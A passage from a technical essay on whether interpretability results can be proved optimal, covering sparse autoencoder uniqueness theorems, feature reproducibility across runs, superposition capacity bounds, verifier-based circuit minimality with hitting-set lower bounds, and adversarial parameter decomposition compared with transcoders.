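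$$p_i\ \ge\ C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$, provided its loss is within a constant factor of the optimum and the data meet some regularity conditions. Nobody has proved that a trained SAE's loss is this close to the optimum, so here a certificate would have to come first.

The guarantee is also weak. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$ and there are far more true features than columns, the theorem covers at most about $\sqrt m$ of them, or 362 for an SAE with 131,072 columns. With 32 active features, the proof also requires a mean squared error below about $10^{-3000}$, in units where every strength is less than 1. A better proof might allow a much larger error, and in the paper's simulations SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees. Still, the theorem can't certify any feature of an SAE that leaves 10% of the variance unexplained.

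Checking restricted isometry for every set of columns is infeasible. Nelson and colleagues instead use a condition that covers only the sets that occur in the data. For two randomly chosen inputs, the features active on either of them must be nearly perpendicular. If two SAEs satisfy this condition and have a small enough error on almost every input, and the data is sufficiently varied, then their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, apart from order and sign. The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the error does, but the theorem doesn't give its size for the error of a real SAE.

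They also measured how well real dictionaries meet a version of this condition. For a set of columns $D_S$, the eigenvalues of $D_S^\top D_S$ all equal 1 if the columns are perpendicular, and at least one is 0 if they are linearly dependent. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average squared distance from 1 was 0.183 for a TopK SAE and 0.114 for an SAE trained to reduce it. These averages can't show that the condition holds, because it depends on the worst eigenvalue. With 40 active features per input, each set has 80 columns, so one zero eigenvalue adds only $1/80$, or 0.0125, to the average.

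In the same experiments, lower error didn't reliably bring more agreement between runs. On synthetic data, the most elaborate SAE reached an error of 0.001, and for the average input, 99.7% of the features active in either of two runs were active in both. On Pythia-160M, the same design had the lowest error of the four compared, 0.148, but also the lowest overlap, 37.5%.

Richness is the least realistic assumption. With 131,072 features and 32 active per input, there are about $10^{128}$ combinations, and the theorem requires all of them to occur. Peng and colleagues used 128 active features in their largest SAEs, which raises the number to about $10^{439}$. Their training data consist of about 90 million embedded texts, so at most that many combinations can occur. Strictly speaking, no finite dataset is rich when $K\ge2$, because finitely many points always fit on finitely many lines.

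Nelson and colleagues need much less. Among other things, they require that for each feature, two inputs can have that feature in common and no other. Hierarchies violate even this. Any two labradors share the dog feature as well as the labrador feature, and this makes the dictionary ambiguous. If $a$ is the dog column with strength $p$, and $b$ is the labrador column with strength $q$, then for any $\lambda\ge0$

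$$pa+qb=(p+\lambda q)\,a+q\,(b-\lambda a).$$

The right-hand side replaces the labrador column with $b-\lambda a$ (rescaled to length 1) and rebuilds the same activation with the same two features active, so infinitely many exact dictionaries have the same size and sparsity. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a weaker version of the recovery principle for hierarchies, in which sufficiently common features fire on nearly the right inputs but their directions may differ.

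### Seventy per cent or thirty

Since the assumptions are hard to check, Peng and colleagues tested what the recovery principle predicts. If a model's activations consist of a fixed set of true features, then SAEs of different sizes, or trained on different texts, should share the most common ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They counted two features as the same if their columns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 70% of the features in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every one of the five larger sizes. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of features matched. Principal components, which are not sparse, matched in at most 15% of cases.

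Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement in what should be an easier test. Their SAEs had the same width, saw the same data in the same order, and differed only in their random initialization. With 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30% of their features. With 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, two runs shared 42%. Across nine such runs, about 35% of a run's features had no match in any of the other eight.

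Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder directions to match, which explains part of the difference, but width probably matters more. When Peng and colleagues changed only the random seed, the share of matching features fell from 91.8% at width 512 to 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. They did not repeat this at 131,072. Paulo and Belrose also found that wider SAEs agree less. The 70% was measured at a width where separate runs mostly agree, whereas they probably don't at the larger width used for the 30%.

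This is roughly what the recovery principle predicts if wide SAEs use most of their columns for rare features. In the SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 features, a random feature that persisted in all larger SAEs was more common than a random feature that did not 80% to 92% of the time. I think this is decent evidence that the common features reflect something in the model. It is much weaker evidence for the uniqueness theorem, which must hold for every feature, including the rare ones that differ from run to run.

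The number of active features also matters. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M from three seeds. With 64 active features, 64% of one run's features had a match in both other runs. This share fell to 56% with 128 active features and 3% with 256, though at 256 most features hardly ever fired.

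Lim and colleagues also expected isolated features to be the most reproducible, but features with many close neighbours in the dictionary recurred more often. This is a problem for certifying the reproducible features, since uniqueness proofs rely on columns being far apart. One possible explanation they give is that crowded regions represent important concepts to which every run devotes many columns.

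### Different features at the same cost

Two runs can disagree completely and still both be optimal. Suppose inputs are spread evenly in all directions of a plane, and a dictionary has three columns at 120 degrees to one another. The dictionary rebuilds every input exactly, because every point in the plane is a non-negative combination of two of the columns. Rotating the dictionary by 60 degrees gives another that also rebuilds every input exactly, with the same average L0 and L1. But each new column has a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest old one, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. Any lower bound that certifies one dictionary also certifies the other.

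Something like this seems to happen in real SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Together, the unstable features span a similar subspace in every run, with fewer effective dimensions than the subspace spanned by the stable features. Apparently, each run divides this similar subspace into different features.

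To test whether this mechanism is enough to cause instability, they built a synthetic dictionary with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 features almost every time, while the ones learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

Unstable features also have little effect on the loss. Each fires on 0.18% of tokens on average, so the roughly 1,600 of them make up only about three of the 64 features active on a typical token. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also built an SAE almost entirely from stable features, pooled from several runs, that reconstructed nearly as well as an ordinary one. With more training, the unstable share falls until it levels off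 at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were far more consistent than TopK SAEs with about as many active features. 81% of their features were stable and only 0.3% were unstable. So the objective with the best-developed lower bounds also gives the most reproducible features, but its reconstructions are less accurate, explaining 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

SAEs trained on different amounts of data can also have similar reconstruction loss but different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. At 50 million tokens, reconstruction was very close to the reference's. But for one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 29% of features matched the reference's, up from 2% at 5 million.

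Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features of such runs eventually agree if the runs share an objective, have enough data, and reach the optimum, and if all optimal solutions have the same features. A certificate with a gap of zero would establish that a run reached the optimum for the data used, but not that all optimal solutions have the same features. A run with a small positive gap would also require a proof that every solution with nearly optimal loss has nearly the same features. The rotated dictionary shows that such a proof can't exist for all data.

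Disagreement between runs is equally poor evidence that training has failed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the non-convexity of the loss. That is probably part of the explanation, but the runs could also disagree if each had found a different global optimum.

### How many features fit in a layer

Another group of results from 2026 bounds the number of features that a layer can store. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider $m$ features, at most $k$ of them active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. Each feature has its own *linear probe*, a fixed direction whose inner product with the activation should give the feature's strength to within $\varepsilon$. They prove that for a fixed $\varepsilon$, a number of dimensions of order

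$$k^2\log m$$

is enough, and that at least order $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac mk$ is necessary. With a nonlinear method such as L1 minimisation, order $k\log(m/k)$ is enough.

The square comes from interference. A probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature, and in the worst case these errors all have the same sign. To keep the total error below $\varepsilon$, each inner product must therefore be below about $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions need a number of dimensions proportional to $(k/\varepsilon)^2 \log m$ to achieve this.

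On a typical input the errors partly cancel, so their total grows like $\sqrt k$ instead of $k$. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves that for any fixed set of $k$ active features and a random dictionary, it is enough to have

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and the activations contain no other noise. For 131,072 features, 32 active at a time, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 4,400 dimensions, close to the 4,096 used in earlier examples. The worst-case guarantee is far more demanding. With the same numbers, the usual argument for random directions needs about 193,000 dimensions, which is more than the number of features, so it would be simpler to give each feature a dimension of its own.

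A capacity bound limits how many features a layer can hold, but proving that a dictionary is minimal requires a lower bound on how many features are needed to reconstruct the activations that actually occur. A layer with room for 131,072 features might produce activations that all lie on one line through the origin, and two columns pointing in opposite directions would then reconstruct all of them. The upper bounds on the necessary dimension also show only that some arrangement of directions works, not that a model has learned it.

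Garg and colleagues' lower bound could in principle refute the claim that linear probes can accurately read all of a dictionary's features for every combination of $k$ features. The claim would be false if the layer had fewer dimensions than the bound requires. But the bound leaves its constant factor unspecified, so it can't yet be used to test the claim for an SAE of a given size.

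## Proving that a circuit is the smallest

Circuits are easier to certify than dictionaries in one respect, because a network has finitely many circuits and a proof that covers all of them needs no assumptions about how the data were generated. Hadad and colleagues have developed the most direct method for such proofs. They define faithfulness over whole regions of inputs, derive lower bounds on the size of a faithful circuit, and compute these bounds for a small trained network.

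### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad and colleagues illustrate four notions of minimality with the exclusive-or network described earlier, in which $v_1$ outputs $x_2$, and $v_2$ and $v_3$ each output $x_1$. Its other components are $v_4$ and $v_5$, which each output $x_1\oplus x_2$, and $v_6$, which always outputs 0. A circuit is faithful if it outputs $x_2$ on all four inputs.

A faithful circuit is *quasi-minimal* if it has at least one component whose removal breaks it. The whole network meets this standard, because removing $v_1$ leaves an output of 0. A circuit is *locally minimal* if removing any single component breaks it. The whole network fails this test, since it works without $v_6$, but $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ passes. (Hadad and colleagues give $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$ as a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but removing any one of the five breaks it, so it is locally minimal too.)

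A circuit is *subset-minimal* if no smaller circuit inside it is faithful. This excludes $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$, which contains the faithful circuit $\{v_1\}$. It allows $\{v_2,v_4\}$, which is faithful because $x_1\oplus(x_1\oplus x_2)=x_2$, while neither component is enough alone. Only a *cardinally minimal* circuit is globally optimal, meaning that no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components. In this example, that circuit is $\{v_1\}$.

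Weaker notions of minimality require far fewer tests of faithfulness. In a network with 72 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about seven tests. It puts the components in some order, removes the first half, and then removes more or fewer depending on whether the remaining circuit is still faithful. A greedy search, which tries removing each component once and leaves it out if the circuit stays faithful, takes 72 tests. Repeating the greedy search until it deletes nothing yields a locally minimal circuit in at most 2,628 tests. None of these searches is guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit in every network.

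### Checking a whole region of inputs

A circuit that matches the network on a few images may stop matching after a tiny change to one of them. Hadad and colleagues therefore define two stronger kinds of faithfulness. One is *input robustness*, which requires the circuit's output to stay within $\delta$ of the network's throughout a region of inputs while the components outside the circuit are held fixed. The region could be, for example, all images whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most $\epsilon$.

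A circuit is *patching-robust* if it matches the network on a given input $x$ even when the components outside the circuit are set to the values they take when the network runs on any input $z$ in a region.

The check for input robustness uses one large network that contains the original network and the circuit side by side, both taking the same input. For a classifier with ten classes, the combined network has 20 outputs. The proof must show that the two outputs for the correct class never differ by more than $\delta$. For patching robustness, the circuit takes input $x$ and the original network takes a different input $z$. Extra connections copy the original network's activations into the circuit in place of the components it leaves out. Checking both properties at once requires the circuit and two copies of the original network, because one copy has to supply the patched values from one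 input while the other computes the reference output for another.

The combined network can then be passed to a *neural network verifier*, a program that proves statements about a network's output over a region of inputs. The verifier they use, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on what each layer can output. If the final bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem into parts and bounds each part separately. It may prove the property, disprove it, or run out of time before doing either.

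Hadad and colleagues ran two versions of the greedy search on four vision networks. One tested faithfulness only on three sample images at a time, and the other required a proof of input robustness around those images.

| Dataset | Components | Search time, sampled / proved | Circuit size, sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that are robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 0.23 s / 2,971 s | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% |
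| MNIST (digits) | 34 neurons | 0.31 s / 612 s | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 0.11 s / 991 s | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 filters | 0.01 s / 180 s | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% |

All the circuits from the second version are robust because the search deletes a component only after the verifier has proved that the rest is still faithful. Requiring proofs adds only one to three components on average, but it makes the search about 13,000 times slower on CIFAR-10. Larger regions also require larger circuits. When $\epsilon$ rises from 0.01 to 0.05 on MNIST, the average proved circuit grows from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits remains robust.

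Patching robustness can be even harder to achieve. On CIFAR-10, with a much smaller tolerance, the proved circuits kept nearly the whole network, an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters. When Hadad and colleagues instead searched with the outside filters set to zero, 46% of the resulting circuits were patching-robust, compared with 33% when they used average values. These percentages exclude the 31% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

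The greedy search proves that its circuits are faithful, but it gives no lower bound on size.

### Every faithful circuit hits every blocking set

The lower bound comes from blocking sets, as in the covering example with three components. If faithfulness is *monotone*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it, we can show that a set $B$ is blocking with one test instead of checking every circuit that avoids it. The test is whether the full network is still faithful after $B$ is removed. If it isn't, every circuit inside the remainder is unfaithful too, because a faithful one would have stayed faithful as the remainder's other components were added.

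Suppose a search has found blocking sets $B_1,\dots,B_m$. Every faithful circuit $C$ contains at least one member of each, and therefore

$$|C|\ \ge\ \min\{\,|H| : H\cap B_j\neq\emptyset \text{ for every } j\,\}.$$

A smallest such $H$ is called a *minimum hitting set*. Finding one is NP-complete in general, but modern solvers are often fast. If $H$ is itself faithful, it attains the bound, so no faithful circuit is smaller.

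Once the search has found all the blocking sets, $H$ must be faithful. If it weren't, the components outside $H$ would form a blocking set, since removing them leaves only $H$. $H$ contains none of those components, so it would miss this set, although it must hit every blocking set. The procedure of Hadad and colleagues therefore tests single components first, then pairs, then triples, and recomputes $H$ after finishing each size. It skips any set that contains a known blocking set.

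In a small example, five components $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ and $e$ contribute 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a network's output on one input, and the output is the sum of these contributions. A circuit is faithful if the contributions it leaves out total at most 5. Faithfulness is monotone because all contributions are positive, so adding a component to a faithful circuit keeps it faithful.

Leaving out $a$ loses 6, so $\{a\}$ is a blocking set. It is the only one with a single component, which gives a bound of 1. Among the pairs without $a$, leaving out $b$ and $c$ loses 7, leaving out $b$ and $d$ loses 6, and leaving out any other pair loses at most 5. The smallest set that hits $\{a\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{b,d\}$ is $\{a,b\}$, which raises the bound to 2. But $\{a,b\}$ is not faithful, because it loses $3+2+1=6$.

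The only triple left to test is $\{c,d,e\}$. Leaving it out loses 6, so it is blocking. No two components hit all four blocking sets, so the bound becomes 3. The circuit $\{a,b,c\}$ has three components and loses only 3, so it is as small as possible. Giving $\{a\}$ a weight of 1 and the other three sets ½ each confirms the bound, because no component receives more than 1 in total and the weights add up to 2.5, which rounds up to 3.

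### When adding a component breaks the circuit

Without monotonicity, the lower bound can be wrong, as it is for the exclusive-or network. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ is faithful, but adding $v_2$ changes its output to $x_1\oplus x_2$. Removing any one of the first five components from the full network breaks it, so the procedure would record five blocking sets with one member each. The smallest hitting set is then $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$, which gives a supposed lower bound of 5, although $\{v_1\}$ alone is enough.

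Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotone under three conditions. The circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust. The region that supplies the patched values must contain the input region. The network's activations must be *closed under concatenation*, meaning that if some components take their values from one input and the rest take theirs from another, the network must produce that same combination on some input.

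Adding a component to a faithful circuit changes that component from a patched value to its value on the current input. That value was already a permitted patch, so the larger circuit is also faithful. Because of this monotonicity, a single greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. If the final circuit contained a smaller faithful one, it would have some component outside the smaller circuit. When the search tested that component, the remaining components would have included the smaller circuit and so been faithful, and the search would have deleted the component.

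Read literally, the third condition forces every neuron after the first layer to be constant over the region. A second-layer neuron's value depends only on the first layer's values. Suppose we take the first layer's values from one input and a second-layer neuron's value from another. The network can produce this combination only if the neuron has the same value on both inputs. The MNIST network has components in three layers, and Hadad and colleagues report no check of this condition.

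One remedy is to let each component outside the circuit vary independently over its own range. That range must include every value the component could compute from permitted inputs and permitted values in earlier layers. Faithfulness is then monotone, because a component added to the circuit can only take values that were already permitted as patches. But the ranges tend to widen with each layer, so circuits that meet this standard would probably be larger.

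Even without monotonicity, the bound holds for the narrower class of circuits that stay faithful whichever other components are added back. Suppose removing $B$ breaks the network. If such a circuit contained nothing from $B$, adding back every other component outside $B$ would produce that broken network, so the circuit would not stay faithful. Every circuit in the class must therefore contain at least one component of $B$. In the exclusive-or example, only $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$ and the whole network belong to this class, and the bound of 5 is correct for them. The bound doesn't apply to $\{v_1\}$, which is faithful only while certain other components stay removed.

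### Lower bounds for fifty digits

Hadad and colleagues computed hitting-set bounds only for the MNIST network, on 50 single images. Circuits had to be input-robust and patching-robust, with $\epsilon=0.01$ for the inputs and 0.012 for the patches. They looked for blocking sets among the 6,579 sets of at most three neurons, though the search could skip some of them, and they limited each test to 30 seconds.

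The smallest hitting set was never larger than the circuit the greedy search found. In some runs the two were equal in size, and in some the verifier proved that the hitting set was a faithful circuit. If faithfulness is monotone and the blocking sets were all identified correctly, those circuits are cardinally minimal.

However, this agreement is not evidence of monotonicity. In the exclusive-or network, the greedy search deletes $v_6$ and then stops with five components. The hitting set consists of the same five and is faithful, so all the checks agree, yet the smallest circuit has only one component.

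Limiting the search to sets of three also weakens the bound in networks with a lot of redundancy. If a network still works after losing any three components, the search finds no blocking sets and the bound is 0, however large the smallest circuit is.

A bound for one image also holds for any circuit that has to work on that image and others. Pooling the blocking sets from several images could give a better bound for a shared circuit, but the experiment treats each image separately.

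### When the verifier runs out of time

A timeout affects the greedy search and the lower bound differently. If the greedy search times out before proving that a component is removable, it can keep the component. The circuit may then be larger than necessary, but it is still faithful.

Treating a timeout as a failure is unsafe for the lower bound. The procedure records a set as blocking if the network without it is not faithful. A timeout shows only that the verifier didn't find a proof, and the network without those components may still be faithful. In the example with five components, suppose the verifier timed out on $\{d\}$ and on $\{e\}$, and the program recorded both as blocking. A hitting set for these two sets, $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ would need at least four components. Since $\{a,b,d,e\}$ is faithful, the program would report it as optimal, although three components are enough.

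Hadad and colleagues classify unfinished queries as "unknown" and exclude them from some of their robustness statistics. But they don't say whether the search for blocking sets counts an unknown result as a failure, or how many of its queries timed out. The published bounds therefore depend on how the program handled these cases.

Recording a set as blocking only when there is a concrete counterexample would solve this problem. A counterexample consists of one input for the circuit and one for the patched values, on which the outputs differ by more than $\delta$. Anyone can check it by running the network a few times. The lower bound would then not depend on the verifier, and any method of searching for counterexamples could contribute to it. The verifier would still be needed to prove that the circuit attaining the bound is faithful.

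### "Minimal" circuits in language models

Research on language-model circuits usually uses weaker tests. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies transformers that find formulas to fit data, calls a circuit minimal if patching any one of its components lowers performance by at least a set amount. This tests only local minimality, so it can't detect groups of components that can be removed together but not individually.

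Niels and Iván, two participants in a 2023–24 AI safety research programme, found a similar problem in the definition used for a well-known circuit in GPT-2. The circuit performs *indirect object identification* (IOI), for example completing "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The definition requires each component to matter when some (possibly empty) set of other components is removed.

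In their counterexample, the network adds the outputs of a component $A$, which does the whole task, and two constant components, which always output −1 and +1. Removing only one of the constants ruins the output, so the full network counts as minimal, even though $A$ alone is just as good. If the researcher treats the two constants as a single component, the network is no longer minimal, so the result depends on how finely the researcher divides the network.

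In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replace a fixed threshold with a statistical test. They measure how much removing each connection, or *edge*, from a circuit changes the task score on average. For comparison, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the added edges, and measure that change. They assume that random paths are irrelevant to the task. The null hypothesis is that removing the original edge has a larger effect than over 90% of these random removals. If the test rejects this hypothesis, they treat the edge as unnecessary.

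Shi and colleagues tested whether six circuits from the literature were minimal. The two synthetic circuits and the two from toy transformers passed, but the two from GPT-2 failed. One of the GPT-2 circuits picks a later year to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and removing about half of its edges left it equally faithful. The other, the IOI circuit, could lose about 20% of its edges.

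Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a failure identifies edges that seem unnecessary, whereas a pass doesn't prove that every edge is needed. One toy circuit passed even though removing a few of its edges had no effect on faithfulness. The random removals in that network changed almost nothing, so even tiny effects looked significant by comparison. The test would also miss the two constants in Niels and Iván's example, because it removes one edge at a time.

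Shi and colleagues also found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness does not fall steadily as they remove edges. They point to components such as *negative mover heads*, attention heads that work against the correct answer. Adding an edge can therefore make a circuit less faithful by this measure, so the hitting-set bound does not hold for all faithful IOI circuits.

Testing every subset of a circuit's edges does not require monotonicity, but it is practical only for very small circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) obtains such circuits by changing the model. Each round removes the least important edges, then trains a small set of additional weights to reproduce the model's original outputs through the remaining edges. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, few enough to test them all. Of the 19 circuits small enough for this test, 11 contained no smaller faithful circuit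 and the other eight did.

This shows that those 11 circuits are subset-minimal under the accuracy test, but a smaller circuit that uses other edges could still exist. Senthil Kumar's graph of GPT-2 has 2,041 edges, so there are about $10^{31}$ possible circuits with 12 edges. The result applies to the retrained model, and the original model's smallest circuit may be quite different.

Edges outside a circuit can often perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits while penalising overlap with circuits they had already found. They obtained two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that share only 96 edges. Both perform the task with 100% accuracy when all other edges are set to zero. They also found a circuit with just three edges. After removing any one of these edges from the network, they could still find good circuits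 among the remaining edges.

If faithfulness were monotone here, the duality would require every blocking set to include at least one of the three edges, since it must hit that circuit. But with such alternatives, none of the three would be a blocking set alone, because other circuits would work without it. The search would therefore find no blocking sets with one edge, and its lower bound would still be 0 when it moved on to pairs. The three-edge circuit would at least narrow the search for pairs. The graph has about 32,500 edges and therefore more than 500 million pairs, but only about 97,500 of them include one of the three.

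Some recent work does not aim for a minimal circuit. *Certified Circuits* guarantees that changes to the dataset don't alter which components the search includes, but it gives no lower bound on circuit size. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports groups of attention heads instead of a minimal set. Its main test keeps 67 heads and the late MLPs, and replaces the output of every other head at the final step of the task with a reference value. When the reference was each head's average over ordinary text, the model's preference for the right answer fell from +1.13 to about −0.8 or −0.9, so these heads were not a faithful circuit under that reference.

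## Lower bounds for decompositions of the weights and for transcoders

If the only aim is to write a weight matrix $W$ as a sum of few rank-one pieces, the rank of $W$ is an exact lower bound on the number of pieces. If $W$ is a sum of $k$ pieces $U_cV_c^\top$, every output $Wx$ is a combination of the $k$ vectors $U_c$, so the outputs span at most $k$ dimensions. The rank $r$ of $W$ is the number of dimensions its outputs span, so $k \ge r$.

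Singular values extend this to approximate sums. They measure how strongly a matrix acts along successive perpendicular directions, from the strongest, $\sigma_1$, downwards. For any $k$ pieces,

$$\Big\|W-\sum_{c=1}^{k}U_cV_c^\top\Big\|_F^2\ \ge\ \sigma_{k+1}^2+\sigma_{k+2}^2+\cdots$$

The sum can only match the part of $W$ whose outputs lie in the space spanned by the $U_c$, and no $k$-dimensional space captures more than $\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2$ of $W$'s squared Frobenius norm. If the singular values are 5, 3, 1 and 0.5, any two pieces leave a squared error of at least $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. Keeping the two strongest singular directions achieves this bound, so the optimality gap is zero.

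### One piece or three from the same matrix

Parameter decomposition can use more pieces than the rank of $W$, and its goal is for few of them to matter on each input. The rank is a poor guide to how many each input needs. For example, if a layer copies three values, $W$ is the 3×3 identity matrix, which has rank 3. If only one value is non-zero at a time, three pieces that each copy one value are enough, and each input needs only one of them.

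If all three values vary freely, almost every input needs at least three pieces. An unimportant piece must be removable on its own without changing the output, so it must output zero on that input. A non-zero piece outputs zero only on inputs perpendicular to the direction it reads. The sum must include at least three non-zero pieces, and nearly every input activates them all. The weights are the same in both cases, so a useful lower bound must also depend on the inputs.

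In the 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the query matrix in the second attention layer is 768 by 768, but only 15 of its pieces are important often enough to count as alive. If the matrix has full rank, as trained matrices usually do, at least 753 more pieces are needed for the sum to equal the matrix exactly. The extra pieces can complete the sum without ever being important, so they don't make the decomposition less sparse.

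### An objective with an adversary in it

Their method is called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), and a follow-up, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), describes it as the state of the art. A second network, trained alongside the pieces, gives each piece a *causal importance* $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. VPD then multiplies the piece by

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1 .$$

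A piece with importance 1 stays at full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, depending on $r_c$. The difference $\Delta$ between $W$ and the sum of the pieces is scaled the same way, with its importance fixed at 0.

Let $K(r)$ be the divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the masked model, and let $s_c$ be the sum of $g_c^p$ over $N$ positions. Apart from constant factors, the objective is

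$$\beta_1\max_r K(r)+\beta_2\,\mathbb E_r K(r)+\frac{\beta_3}{N}\sum_c s_c+\frac{\beta_4}{N}\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c)+\beta_5\|\Delta\|_F^2 .$$

The second term averages over random masks. The 2025 version of the method by Bushnaq and colleagues used only random masks, which can greatly underestimate the worst case. VPD adds the first term and approximates the maximum by gradient ascent on $r$.

The third term limits the number of important pieces, and the fourth favors splitting pieces that do two unrelated jobs. A piece that is fully important at 1,000 positions contributes about 9,970 to the fourth sum. Two pieces that are each fully important at 500 positions contribute about 8,970 in total, so splitting the piece reduces its contribution by a tenth.

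The adversary can be too strong. Suppose 100 unused pieces each add noise of +0.01 or −0.01 to an output. The noise mostly cancels, to a total of around 0.1, but an adversary that removes every negative contribution raises the total to about 0.5. To prevent the adversary from tailoring $r$ to each text in this way, Bushnaq and colleagues make it use the same $r$ for every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition.

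### Which terms block a convex bound

The sparsity terms have simple convex lower bounds. Training lowers $p$ from 2 to 0.4, and the penalty $g^p$ is not convex once $p$ falls below 1. At $p=0.4$, for example, the penalty at $g=0.5$ is 0.76, which is above 0.5, the average of its values at 0 and 1. But $g^{0.4}$ is never below $g$ for $g$ between 0 and 1, so replacing it with $g$ gives a convex lower bound. The same replacement works in the fourth term, because $s\log_2(1+s)$ is increasing and convex in $s$. Letting the importances be free numbers, instead of outputs of a second network, is another valid relaxation.

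The last term contains the products $U_cV_c^\top$, which are not jointly convex in the two vectors. The previous methods for dictionaries can handle such products if the number of pieces is unlimited. The reconstruction terms are much harder, because $K(r)$ passes the masked weights through four layers of attention and nonlinear neurons, and no known convex function is both tractable and a close lower bound on $K(r)$.

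Replacing the maximum over $r$ with the value at one fixed $r$ can only lower the objective, which keeps a lower bound valid, but simple choices of $r$ lower it too much. At $r=1$ every piece has full strength, so the masked model matches the original and the error is zero apart from anything lost with $\Delta$. At $r=0$ only the important pieces remain, and a lookup table becomes possible again. If a matrix $W$ receives the vector $h$, the single piece $(Wh)h^\top/\|h\|^2$ gives the right output. With unlimited pieces, one important piece per matrix is therefore enough at every position, or 24 for the whole model. The actual decomposition uses 205. A bound that uses only $r=0$ cannot show that more than 24 are necessary, so a useful proof has to use many masks together.

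The adversary also makes the *upper* bound uncertain. Gradient ascent finds a bad mask, but not necessarily the worst one, so a decomposition's true objective value may be higher than the measured value. For most objectives in this field, evaluating the solution is the easy part of a certificate, but here it requires a proof about all masks.

### Better than transcoders, on some terms

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once and measuring how much the model's prediction loss increased. With the usual training objectives, VPD increased the loss less at the same sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active pieces per matrix, active pieces per MLP output or active parameters.

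Part of VPD's advantage came from its objective, because VPD trains on the model's final predictions while transcoders usually imitate one layer at a time. When transcoders also trained on final predictions, the best did better than VPD, with an increase of 0.23 against VPD's 0.42 in one comparison. But their performance depended heavily on the training conditions. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations had increases of about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations altered by earlier transcoders. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in both conditions.

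When the number of pieces VPD was allowed to use rose eightfold, the number that were ever important stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the features they had. This could be because the minimum is near 6,500, or because the same training procedure kept stopping at similar suboptimal solutions.

The pieces changed a lot across random seeds. Matching each piece to its closest counterpart in another run gave an average cosine similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The average is low partly because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines of their vectors, which averaged 0.48 for the writing directions and 0.52 for the reading directions. Directions averaged 0.81 in transcoders trained layer by layer and 0.44 in transcoders trained on final predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a whole space of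 optimal decompositions.

None of these comparisons rules out a decomposition that uses, say, 50 pieces per position with the same error.

### Transcoders as small ReLU networks

A transcoder is a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, fitted to the outputs of an MLP layer. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, give an exact convex form for training networks of this shape. Let the rows of $X$ be $n$ recorded inputs and let $y$ list the $n$ target values of a single output. The problem is

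$$\min_{u_j,\alpha_j}\ \tfrac12\Big\|\sum_j (Xu_j)_+\alpha_j-y\Big\|_2^2+\frac\beta2\sum_j\big(\|u_j\|_2^2+\alpha_j^2\big),$$

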